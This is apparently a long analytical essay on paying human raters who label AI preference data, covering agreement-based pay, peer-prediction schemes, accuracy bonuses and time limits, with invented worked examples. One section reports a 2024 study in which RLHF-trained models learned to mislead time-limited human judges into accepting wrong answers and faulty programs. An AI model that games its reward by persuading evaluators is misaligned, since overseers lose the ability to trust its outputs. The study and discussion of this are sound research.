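Self-consistency checks are poor at catching raters who follow a rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer gives the same label both times and looks more careful than a careful rater. Even a rater who picks the longer answer only 90% of the time gives matching labels in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for someone who chooses at random. A bonus for self-consistency therefore gives careless raters a reason to follow a rule instead of choosing at random, which is more harmful. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues' model excludes this behavior by assumption.

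Known-answer items have a similar weakness if length predicts the right answer. Suppose the longer answer is correct on 70% of the check items and raters need 75% accuracy to earn the bonus. A rater who otherwise guesses at random must be careful on half the items to reach 75% on average, while one who otherwise picks the longer answer needs to be careful on only a sixth.

A developer could avoid this by choosing check items so that the longer answer is right exactly half the time, and scoring the two halves separately. The half-careful rater who flips a coin would score 75% on both halves, while the one who favours length would score 95% where the longer answer is right and 55% where it is wrong. With 50 items of each kind, luck would typically move that 40-point difference by only about 8 points. If the bonus depended on the lower of the two scores, a rater would do worse by favouring length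 than by flipping a coin, and also worse than by being careful, provided the bonus made up for the extra effort.

This design is untested, and it works only for shortcuts that the developer has thought of. Choosing check items by a reward model's confidence could also undermine the design. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers will be most confident when the longer answer is also the better one, so this method will tend to leave out comparisons in which a short answer clearly beats a long one. Experts would have to find those comparisons by hand.

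## Pay that depends on agreeing with other raters

Check items need an answer that somebody already knows. Most comparisons have no known answer, so developers can only check a rater's label against other people's labels. They send some comparisons to two or more raters and count the matches. The agreement score can decide a rater's bonus, or whether they get any work the next week.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call basing pay on agreement with other workers a natural solution, because those workers' reports are the only available information about the truth. Monitoring everyone's work would take as long as doing it, and they find that random spot checks and known-answer tasks waste too much effort at the scale needed.

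A rater who earns money by matching others is paid to predict their labels. If everyone examines the answers properly, a rater's own honest judgement is usually the best prediction of a colleague's label. But when a rater notices something that most colleagues have missed, the best prediction differs from the rater's honest judgement.

### A wrong answer that most raters pick

In the ibuprofen example, answer B is longer and friendlier but wrong. Suppose a rater spends eight minutes looking up the drug interaction, finds the mistake, and expects 70% of colleagues to pick B without checking. If the bonus is $1 for matching one colleague chosen at random, the rater can expect to earn 30 cents on average for the honest label and 70 cents for choosing B. Checking therefore can't raise the rater's expected bonus, and acting on what they found lowers it by 40 cents. With a $10 bonus, the honest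 label would cost them $4.

Whether checking pays depends on how many colleagues check. Suppose the longer answer is wrong in a quarter of comparisons. A share $h$ of colleagues check and always label correctly, while the rest pick the longer answer. With a bonus of $b$, a check is worth

$$b \times \tfrac14 \times (2h - 1)$$

if $h$ is above one half, and nothing otherwise. The check matters only when the longer answer is wrong, and in those cases the honest label matches a colleague with probability $h$ instead of $1-h$. If a check costs the rater $2 of time, the developer has to offer:

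| Colleagues who check | Bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | $8 |
| 80% | $13.33 |
| 60% | $40 |
| 50% or fewer | No bonus is large enough |

The $8 in the top row equals the bonus per documented error in the earlier calculation, so in a careful workforce, paying for agreement can work as well as paying for documented errors. But if so many hurried newcomers join that fewer than half of the raters check, those who do check lose their financial reason to continue.

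The developer can't detect this from the agreement score. When 30% of raters choose A, the right ibuprofen answer, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Once the careful 30% switch to B, agreement is 100% and every label is wrong. With the original 70/30 split, the reward model scored B about 0.85 higher than A. With unanimous labels, that gap has no upper limit.

### Yes men

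Vendors often score a rater against a reviewer instead of a colleague. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), the classic economic analysis of this situation, showed why workers conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the model, in which a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can research it, and more work gives a more accurate estimate. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

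This works as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. The employee's best guess at the boss's figure is then their own best estimate of the truth, and better research brings the two figures closer on average. Problems arise when the employee can also learn about the boss's opinion. Say the research points to 40, and a remark suggests that the boss thinks 60. If both are equally good guides to the boss's figure, the employee does best by reporting 50. The boss takes this as independent support for a high number, although the report partly reflects the boss's own opinion.

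Prendergast argues that workers' wish to conform comes from the firm's need to make them work hard. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. For raters, a flat wage avoids the reason to lie that a bonus for effort can create, but it also gives them little reason to make an effort.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, claim that firms don't have to choose between full effort and the truth, because an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, gets both. A vendor that simply pays for matches uses a much cruder contract, so their result gives little reassurance about current practice. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men, and that firms may do better with bureaucratic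 rules and pay that depends less on performance.

A rater scored on agreement with a reviewer is in the same position as the employee. The rater learns from feedback on past labels what the reviewer likes, perhaps bullet points or a reassuring tone. If the reviewer scores 20 raters, all 20 have a reason to favor the same things, and the reward model learns one person's taste from data that looks like agreement among many people. This is an inference from the model of the employee, and nobody seems to have measured it in preference data.

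*Why Yes Men* notes that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment and discourage employees from comparing notes. Real bosses usually do the opposite, and the post suggests this is because their own bosses think less of managers whose subordinates disagree with them. A reviewer at an annotation vendor might reveal their preferences for the same reason. Secrecy also makes it harder to explain the guidelines to a rater who has misunderstood them.

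Conformity is reasonable when the rater's role is to predict how the designers would judge cases they have no time to judge themselves. It does harm when the rater has checked something that a reviewer could be wrong about.

### How a second opinion limits favouritism

Tirole worried about supervisors who side with the worker, and comparing their reports with a second observation can discourage this. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, extend a model by Prendergast and Topel with the same three tiers. The firm makes its own noisy observation $y_f$ of the worker's performance and pays the manager

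$$w_m = w_0 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(\text{manager's report} - y_f)^2$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the penalty on disagreement. The manager likes the worker and inflates the report by $\eta\tau/\lambda$. Here $\eta$ is how much the manager cares about the worker's pay and $\tau$ is how strongly the report affects it. Doubling the penalty halves the favouritism.

The worker in this model also flatters the manager by stating opinions closer to the manager's own. A higher penalty also reduces this flattery, because it limits how much the manager can reward it. Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave this way too. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos report that Robin and colleagues (2014) found that many workers moved their stated opinions towards their manager's, and that low performers revised theirs more.

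The penalty has a side effect. Even a manager with no favourites reports

$$\varphi\, y_m + (1-\varphi)\, e^*$$

where $y_m$ is what the manager saw, $e^*$ is the effort everyone expects, and $\varphi$ is the share of the variation in $y_m$ that reflects real differences in talent. If everyone expects 10, the manager sees 16, and half the variation is measurement error, the report is 13. This is honest, as 13 is also the manager's best estimate, but the unusual observation reaches the firm looking more ordinary. A preference label can't move halfway. A rater who expects the longer answer to win and finds a doubtful flaw in it will often just record the longer answer.

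### Paying for agreement that is better than expected

Economists and computer scientists have designed schemes that pay raters for matching each other without rewarding an answer just for being popular. The same invented workforce can show how they work. The longer answer is wrong in a quarter of comparisons, 30% of raters check, and the rest always pick the longer one, so raters choose the shorter answer only 7.5% of the time overall (a quarter of 30%).

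Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe it as paying people for reports that help to predict other people's reports. The developer converts each label into a forecast of a colleague's label and pays according to how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the developer knows that when a careful rater picks the shorter answer, a colleague does the same 30% of the time, and that when a careful rater picks the longer one, a colleague never picks the shorter. The developer could pay

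$$1 - (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

dollars, where the outcome is 1 if the colleague picks the shorter answer and 0 if not. A rater who has found the ibuprofen error believes that the chance is 30%. The honest label produces exactly that forecast and earns 79 cents on average. The popular label produces a forecast of zero and earns 70. The honest label now pays more even though most colleagues will disagree with it.

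But the advantage of checking is small. A rater who checks earns an average of 94.75 cents per comparison, and one who always picks the longer answer earns 92.5. For the difference to cover a $2 check, the developer would have to multiply the payments by about 89. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that peer prediction was designed for people who already have an opinion, such as customers reviewing a product, and not for people who must first work to form one.

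Raters can also earn more by always picking the longer answer. If they all do this, every forecast is correct and everyone earns the full dollar. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because no rater gains by deviating alone and the labels carry no information about quality. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, peer prediction has equilibria in which everyone always gives the same report, and at least one of them can pay more than telling the truth. The developer can design payments to rule this out, but only under restrictive assumptions, including that it knows all the relevant probabilities.

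Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the developer to know them. Each rater gives a label and also predicts what share of raters will choose each answer. Apart from a separate payment for good predictions, a label earns

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

where the average is a geometric mean. In the ibuprofen case, the 30% who checked predict that 30% will choose the shorter answer, and the others predict the usual 7.5%. The average prediction is about 11%. The actual share is 30%, so the shorter answer scores +0.97. The longer answer is less common than people predicted, 70% against 85%, and scores −0.20. A correct minority can therefore outscore the majority if it is larger than people expected.

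Telling the truth is also the best-paid equilibrium under the truth serum, but only when very many people judge each item, which a developer would rarely pay for. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe a later version that works with small groups, but there groups earn the most when their members all give the same report without looking at the item.

### The Dasgupta-Ghosh score

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own mechanism needs only labels and a few raters per item. It pays for a match and then subtracts the amount of agreement to expect anyway, given how the two raters label other items. If $x_i$ and $x_c$ are the shares of "shorter" labels that the rater and a colleague gave on other comparisons, the score is

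$$\text{match (1 or 0)} - \big[x_i x_c + (1-x_i)(1-x_c)\big]$$

A rater who always picks the longer answer matches a colleague 92.5% of the time, but the expected agreement is also 92.5%, so the score is zero. A rater who checks and labels honestly matches only 82.5% of the time. Because this rater chooses the shorter answer in a quarter of cases, the expected agreement is lower, at 71.25%, and the average score is about 0.11.

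The honest label scores higher overall, even though on the ibuprofen comparison alone it matches only 30% of the time and the popular label matches 70%, because each label also affects the rater's scores on other comparisons. One more "longer" label raises the agreement expected elsewhere by 0.85 in total (0.925 − 0.075). The popular label therefore gains 0.40 from matching more often but loses 0.85, so the honest label scores 0.45 points higher. To cover a $2 check, the developer would have to pay about $18 per point.

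In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and no rater earns more in any other equilibrium. They assume that each item has a true answer with two possible values, that raters who try are right at least half the time, and that raters who don't try guess at random. The first assumption may not hold for questions of tone. The last fails when raters who don't try follow a rule of thumb instead of guessing.

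### When raters share a shortcut

The result changes because rating screens typically record whether the rater chose the first or second of two randomly ordered answers, not whether they chose the longer one.

| Rater | Share of matches | Score with labels "shorter" and "longer" | Score with labels "first" and "second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and labels honestly | 82.5% | 0.113 | 0.325 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 92.5% | 0 | 0.425 |
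| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a rater who always picks the longer answer chooses "first" about half the time. The expected agreement is then only 50%, so half of the matches with other length-followers look like careful work. Recording the labels as "shorter" and "longer" exposes the shortcut, because the rater then gives the same answer every time. As with balanced check items, this works only for shortcuts the developer has thought of.

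Standard agreement statistics have the same weakness. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, explains Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label. If two raters mark 90% of answers as acceptable at random, they agree 82% of the time, but kappa is zero. If two raters always choose the longer answer and the order is random, $P_o$ is 1, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is a perfect 1. James treats agreement as an indicator of reliability that depends on context, and not as an absolute measure of quality.

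Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that if every item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who reports truthfully and is right more often than not, full effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium. But their model doesn't cover cues that raters share, such as length. Suppose 5% of raters are trusted and always right, everyone else judges by length, and length is unrelated to quality. With labels recorded as "first" and "second", a perfectly accurate newcomer would score 0.025 on average, while one who judged by length would score 0.475.

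The truth serum has a subtler problem. If no rater checks the answers and everyone reports which one feels more reliable, the serum can pay them for reporting that feeling honestly, even if it comes from friendly wording.

Asking more raters doesn't help much when they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that standard quality control based on agreement doesn't remove bias caused by raters' shared working conditions. When raters' errors are correlated, their collective verdict also looks better supported than it is. By a standard statistical formula, five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent raters.

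Tying scores to somebody who does check can weaken a shared shortcut. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) describes a peer-grading hierarchy in which each worker is scored against a supervisor's answers. In that model, the incentive to be truthful doesn't fade as the hierarchy gets deeper. If one expert checked ten reviewers and each reviewer checked ten raters, the expert's care could affect 110 people. The raters would still have an incentive to study their reviewer's habits, as Prendergast's workers do.

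### What agreement scores catch cheaply

Agreement scores are good at catching people who click at random. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) give the example of a worker rating search results who would rather pick a relevance level at random than make the effort to look. Such a worker doesn't coordinate with anyone, so their ratings match other raters' only as often as chance would produce.

Suppose careful raters each pick the better answer 90% of the time. Two of them will agree on 82% of comparisons, while someone clicking at random will agree with either of them on 50%. Over 100 shared comparisons, luck typically moves the random clicker's agreement rate by about 5 percentage points, so the 32-point gap is far too large to be luck. At $1 a label, the extra labels needed to check agreement cost at most $100, and nothing if the developer was already buying several labels per comparison. Checking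 agreement works much less well on close calls. If careful raters split 60 to 40, they agree with each other only 52% of the time, barely more than they agree with the random clicker.

Low agreement can also have causes that aren't the raters' fault. James lists unclear instructions, too little training and a subjective task among the possible causes. A developer that responds to a low score by checking the guidelines can learn from it without cutting any rater's pay.

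### What happened when researchers paid for agreement

The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the ibuprofen example. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on workers doing content analysis in an online labour market. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think ahead about their peers' responses and tied a financial incentive to this. Most of the other incentives had weak effects. Results varied a lot with the difficulty of the task, and workers in India did significantly worse than those in the US under every scheme.

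Thinking about peers did not make workers less accurate, although the yes-men model might suggest it would. This is probably because they expected their peers to get the answers right, which puts them in the upper rows of the bonus table. Agreement pay probably works better for content analysis than for comparisons where the popular answer looks good but is wrong.

There is little later evidence on the more elaborate schemes, and most of it is weak. Researchers tried to replicate an earlier positive result for the truth serum. They found no significant difference between people paid by it and people paid only for finishing the survey, although they could not rule out a small effect. Part of the difficulty is explaining the payments. A rater told about the Dasgupta-Ghosh score would have to believe that a label can raise their total pay even if it usually doesn't match other raters' labels.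 If they don't believe this, they will probably pick the popular answer.

The 2025 and 2026 work on agreement-based pay for RLHF preference labels is mostly theoretical. Liu and colleagues list contracts that compare annotators with each other among the existing quality controls, but argue that these don't transfer well to preference comparisons with no true label. There still seems to be no field test that pays some raters for agreement and others a flat wage, then compares the models trained on their labels.

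### Choosing raters and labels by agreement

Developers can also use agreement to decide whom to hire. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The test measured how often candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and how closely their rankings of outputs matched the researchers'. The soft cut-off was 75% agreement on both.

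The contractors who passed the test later agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed about 77% of the time. The study wasn't designed to evaluate the screening, but there is no sign in its figures that screening made raters agree more. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention another limit of such tests, that people may try hard until they qualify and then relax.

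Developers seem to publish less now about how they select raters, and most of the recent detail comes from workers. If GlobalLogic's 97% accuracy target is measured against a reviewer's opinion, a rater can disagree with the reviewer on only three items in a hundred and still meet it.

Requiring raters to agree with their colleagues can remove the careful ones. In the invented workforce, careful raters match a random colleague 82.5% of the time, while those who always pick the longer answer match 92.5% of the time. A developer that required 90% agreement would eventually dismiss every careful rater.

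Filtering labels for agreement also strengthens whichever answer most raters already choose. A developer might send each comparison to two raters and keep only those on which they agree. In the ibuprofen case, both raters choose the wrong answer 49% of the time and the right one 9% of the time. The right answer's share of the remaining labels therefore falls from 30% to about 16%, and the reward gap in favour of the wrong answer doubles from 0.85 to about 1.7. Where 70% of raters are right, the same filter raises the right answer's share to 84%.

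The discarded comparisons may be the most useful ones. In this workforce, two raters disagree only when the longer answer is wrong and just one of them has checked, which happens in 10.5% of all comparisons. An expert who reviewed only those would correct 42% of the cases where the longer answer is wrong. In practice, raters also disagree because of taste or random clicking, so an expert would find fewer errors per comparison. A bonus for matching would leave the expert fewer useful disagreements to review, because the raters who check would stop recording the errors they find.

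## Raters with a time limit and a bonus for accuracy

A developer that knows the right answers can pay raters for being correct rather than for agreement. Such a bonus should improve their judgement if trying harder would help and they have enough time to do so. Experiments on paid online work give fairly good evidence about effort, but there is much less evidence about time.

### Higher pay and better work

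In 2009, Mason and Watts tested pay levels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers sorted traffic-camera pictures into the order they were taken. The researchers assigned each worker to one of three pay grades, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette's report on a talk by Watts. Better-paid workers did more of the task but were no more accurate.

Mason and Watts explain this by anchoring. Workers judged the task's worth by its pay, so the better-paid ones thought it was worth more and saw no reason to take extra care. The method of payment made more difference. Paying workers for completing a set quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per piece. Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, also warn that pay per task may lead people to finish as fast as possible at the expense of accuracy.

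Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus for good performance made no difference by itself. But when people did two tasks in a row, raising the bonus for the second improved effort and quality, and lowering it reduced them. If raters react the same way, cutting their pay partway through a project, as contractors alleged Mercor did, could harm their work more than paying the lower rate from the start.

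### When a bonus for accuracy works

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) help explain why such results conflict. They tested accuracy bonuses on four Mechanical Turk tasks with a base payment of $0.50 and a typical bonus of $1.

| Task | Workers | Effect of the accuracy bonus | Link between time spent and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1,000 | 1.3 more typos found | 0.42 more typos per minute |
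| Judging whether pairs of pictures are identical | 800 invited | More correct answers | 0.17 more correct answers per minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | None |
| Transcribing strongly accented speech | 400 | No significant effect | None |

The bonus helped only on the two tasks where people who spent longer also did better, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive tasks. Workers transcribing handwriting already got about 95% of words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Workers transcribing speech got only 75% right, and none of the three targets tested for earning the bonus raised that figure. They may have been limited by how well they understood the accents.

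This explanation rests on a pattern across four tasks, which Ho and colleagues accept isn't causal evidence. People who spend longer on a task may simply be more conscientious. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 papers on incentives, mostly laboratory studies, and found a similar pattern. Payment by results helped on memory and clerical tasks, where effort improves performance.

In the proofreading task, the bonus also had to be large enough. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar across the amounts tested. This could explain why Shaw and colleagues saw little benefit from most of their financial incentives, since they offered only 3 cents on top of 30. Even so, workers under their two best schemes, the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with others, averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08,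 according to the researchers, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011).

Ho and colleagues' workers also responded to how the researchers described the target. Some had to find 25% of the typos that other workers found, which comes to at most five. Others had to find five typos. The first group found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were and aimed higher to be safe. This fits the earlier point that raters can do just enough to meet a target only if they know what it is. A target of 100% produced no significant improvement, possibly because some people gave up.

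### Why a flat payment can act like a bonus

Unlike Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues found that paying everyone more also improved proofreading. Workers who received an unconditional extra dollar found 1.3 more typos than those on the base payment, about the same gain as with the accuracy bonus. Because only about half the workers earned the accuracy bonus, it cost an average of $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar.

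Their explanation is that workers fear rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a requester who dislikes the work can refuse to pay, and a refusal also damages the worker's approval rating. Ho and colleagues therefore describe a worker who chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

$$p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

where $p$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of working to that standard. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept.

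As an invented example, suppose that careful work takes extra time worth 30 cents to a worker, who believes it raises the chance of being paid from 70% to 95%. Care then adds 12.5 cents to the expected payment if the base payment is $0.50, which is too little to justify the time, and 37.5 cents if it is $1.50, which is enough. If the requester guarantees payment, care adds nothing at either rate. In the experiment, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when they were promised payment for finding at least one.

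Ho and colleagues think Mason and Watts saw no such effect because their instructions may already have told workers what standard to expect. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments Using Crowdsourced Online Samples* stresses that workers know a requester can check their work and deny payment. A developer can also threaten to deny its raters payment, but the threat is weaker for preference labels because they are harder to check.

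### Paid for correct verdicts, with three or ten minutes

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. These people worked under much better conditions than most commercial raters. For the question-answering part, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a practice round they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with the model blindly. For the programming part, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing those who cheated or were overly careless.

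Each question came with a long passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A rater who was always right and used the full three minutes would earn $60 an hour, compared with the $17.47 that generalist raters at GlobalLogic reported. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. They earned up to $9 per program.

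The raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each part without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

| Task and source of the training reward | Time limit | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, simple automatic tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

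After the AI model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the paid and screened raters did worse than a coin flip at judging its output. Most of them got worse individually, including nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people can't account for the increase in errors.

Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Raters who judged answers used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and ran slightly more tests.

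The payments gave raters little reason to try. Someone who flipped a coin would have earned an average of $2.25 per question, and a rater with the 40.8% error rate would have earned about $2.39. An extra 14 cents is poor pay for three minutes of reading, so raters probably made most of the effort for other reasons, such as pride in the work or the wish to keep the job.

The programmers didn't seem to maximize their pay. A correct verdict paid $9 if they claimed to be 100% sure and $4 if they claimed to be 75% sure, while a wrong one paid $1 and $2 respectively. Claiming certainty always paid more on average, because even someone with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 that way, more than the $4 maximum for claiming to be 75% sure. Yet after RLHF, the increase in wrong programs marked as correct came mainly from verdicts with 75% confidence. The programmers may have disliked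 the risk or answered honestly. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

### Where the time limit came in

Wen and colleagues gave every rater three minutes and the same bonus, so the results cannot show whether they would have done better with ten minutes or worse with a flat wage.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, raters could read only about a fifth of a passage or search it for a few details. They used all the available time, which suggests that the limit constrained them, and it probably contributed to the error rate of over 40% before RLHF. But the limit was the same after RLHF, so it can't by itself explain why the error rate rose.

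The time limit also had no effect on the reward for the question-answering model. The task-specific reward model learned from people whom other researchers had told to do their best, with no time limit. The general one learned from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Error rates rose by 15.6 points after training with the task-specific reward model, compared with 7.4 points with the general one. This counts against blaming time pressure for the misleading outputs, although the two sets of labels also differed in many other ways.

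The programming reward more closely reflected how hurried raters work. In a pilot study, the programmers typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This rule matched the raters' verdicts better than the full set of tests did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.49). Nobody tested whether raters with more time or a bigger bonus would have checked more thoroughly.

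Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Raters accepted these models' wrong answers far less often. RLHF therefore doesn't inevitably make outputs harder to judge, and the flawed reward appears to have caused the problem.

The question-answering result may exaggerate how much RLHF would mislead raters when the model has the information it needs. The summary of the training data lists the question and the two options as the model's input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model never saw the text it was arguing about. It could hardly learn to answer more accurately, so persuasion was the easier way to raise its reward. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and the increase may be larger or smaller in the systems of 2026.

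In the study, raters working to a deadline were misled even though they were carefully screened, made a real effort and were offered a bonus for correct verdicts. This does not show that the deadline made the model misleading.

### How a deadline could strengthen a bias

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements, citing older research on how people make choices. The drift-diffusion model, a standard tool in psychology for studying quick decisions, shows why this could matter for training. In the model, a person collects noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold, then chooses that option. Someone in a hurry sets a lower threshold and so decides on less evidence.

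Suppose a rater starts with a slight lean towards longer answers. Let $a$ be the height of the bar and $z$ the size of the lean, measured on the same scale. If two answers are equally good, the rater picks the longer one with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{z}{2a}$$

Halving the bar doubles the effect of the lean. The table uses a lean of 0.4 and bars of 1.1 and 0.55, with the evidence set so that an unbiased rater who takes their time picks the better answer 90% of the time.

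| Choice | Higher bar | Half the bar |
|---|---|---|
| No lean: picks the better answer | 90% | 75% |
| Lean towards length: picks the better answer when it is shorter | 76% | 29% |
| Lean towards length: picks the longer of two equally good answers | 68% | 86% |

As with the earlier coin flips and rules of thumb, hurrying only adds noise to the unbiased rater's choices, but it can turn a clear majority for the right answer into a clear majority for the wrong one when the rater favours longer answers. If a reward model were fitted to that second rater's choices between equally good answers, it would score the longer answer about 0.76 higher when the rater takes their time and about 1.85 higher when they hurry.

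These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the lean stays the same size when the rater hurries. Psychologists developed the model for choices that take seconds, and looking up drug interactions takes longer. The calculation shows how a time limit could turn a mild bias into a strong one, but it is not evidence that real deadlines do this to preference labels.

### Using response times in training

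How long a rater takes may also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, because people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use response times in training.

Their method groups comparisons that should have similar timing, such as those judged by the same rater, because some people are faster than others. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then fits the reward model so that the winning answer scores higher and the gap tends to be larger for faster decisions. In their illustration, a choice made in 1.2 seconds gets a score gap of 1.7, and one made in 2.3 seconds gets a gap of 0.5.

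In tests on artificial data, the method matched ordinary reward modelling with 61 to 83% as many comparisons. But Kaufmann and colleagues simulated the response times, partly with a drift-diffusion model. Their test on language data used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so the results do not show how well the method works with the response times of real, paid raters.

Pay could easily make response time a misleading measure of how strongly a rater prefers an answer. A rater might spend eight minutes checking the two ibuprofen answers and correctly choose A, then skim the next comparison and pick the longer answer in ten seconds. The method would treat the ten-second choice as the stronger preference. Grouping by rater doesn't solve this, because the same person made both choices. If the rater is paid per item and skims often, training would give the most weight to the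 labels that took the least thought. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that response times also depend on factors such as task complexity, and their method can group comparisons by these too. But a developer would still need some other way to tell a confident choice from a careless one.

### Ability or motivation

Some of this evidence suggests that raters are limited more by knowledge and skill than by effort. A bonus didn't help people understand strong accents, and Wen and colleagues' raters made more mistakes without trying less hard. If ability is the main limit, a developer would do better to hire experts, give raters useful tools or let them skip prompts they don't understand than to pay bigger bonuses.

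The proofreading and picture tasks support the opposite view. Their workers could do better, and a $1 bonus was enough to make them try, though the improvement was modest, at 1.3 typos out of 20. Laboratory evidence also suggests that a very small bonus can make performance worse. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, described by Ho and colleagues, students offered a very small bonus for answering IQ questions did worse than students offered none, although a large enough bonus improved performance.

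When raters of AI outputs lack knowledge, effort can make up for it on some tasks but not others. A rater without medical training can look up whether ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets, but may be unable to judge a mathematical proof however hard they try. And if a rater has no real opinion on which of two greetings is better, training or paying them won't give them one.

Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot with flat pay before offering a bonus, and plotting the time people spend against the quality of their work. If slower workers do no better, a bonus is unlikely to help. For preference labels, the pilot would have to use check items with known answers. A developer should probably run it separately for each type of prompt, because a result for medical facts may not apply to tone.

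A time limit can prevent raters from checking answers even when the bonus is large enough to make them want to. The ibuprofen check takes eight minutes. A rater with no limit will do it if the bonus is large enough, but a rater who has to finish in five minutes, as some of Google's raters reportedly did, has to rely on what they already know or on how the answers look.

Suppose errors take between two and twelve minutes to confirm, spread evenly over that range. Even a perfectly motivated rater can confirm at most 30% of them with five minutes per comparison, or 80% with ten, and doubling the bonus changes neither figure. Training on labels made under the five-minute limit would therefore penalise the model much less for errors that take longer than five minutes to confirm than for quicker ones.

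## Outputs that save raters effort, seen as payment for approval

Even a rater with no time limit may decide a check isn't worth the time. If approving an answer lets the rater skip ten minutes of checking, the time saved could count as one of Tirole's side transfers.

In a footnote on non-monetary transfers, Tirole cites the sociologist Melville Dalton's account of foremen who lightened factory chemists' workload by helping to cut the number of analyses.

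Applying this to RLHF is an inference. A bribe affects a verdict because the supervisor gets it only for that verdict, so saved effort can act as a bribe only if approving an answer takes less effort than rejecting it. Reading time often doesn't meet this condition, because a rater who reads both answers to the end has spent the same time whichever one they choose. Checking is more likely to meet it, because a rater can approve a plausible answer without further work but usually has to look for a reason to reject it.

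### Paying the supervisor not to look

In Tirole's model, the worker and the supervisor make their deal after the supervisor has found proof or failed to find any. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A rater who approves without checking is closer to this earlier deal, because that rater never finds the flaw and so has no evidence to hide.

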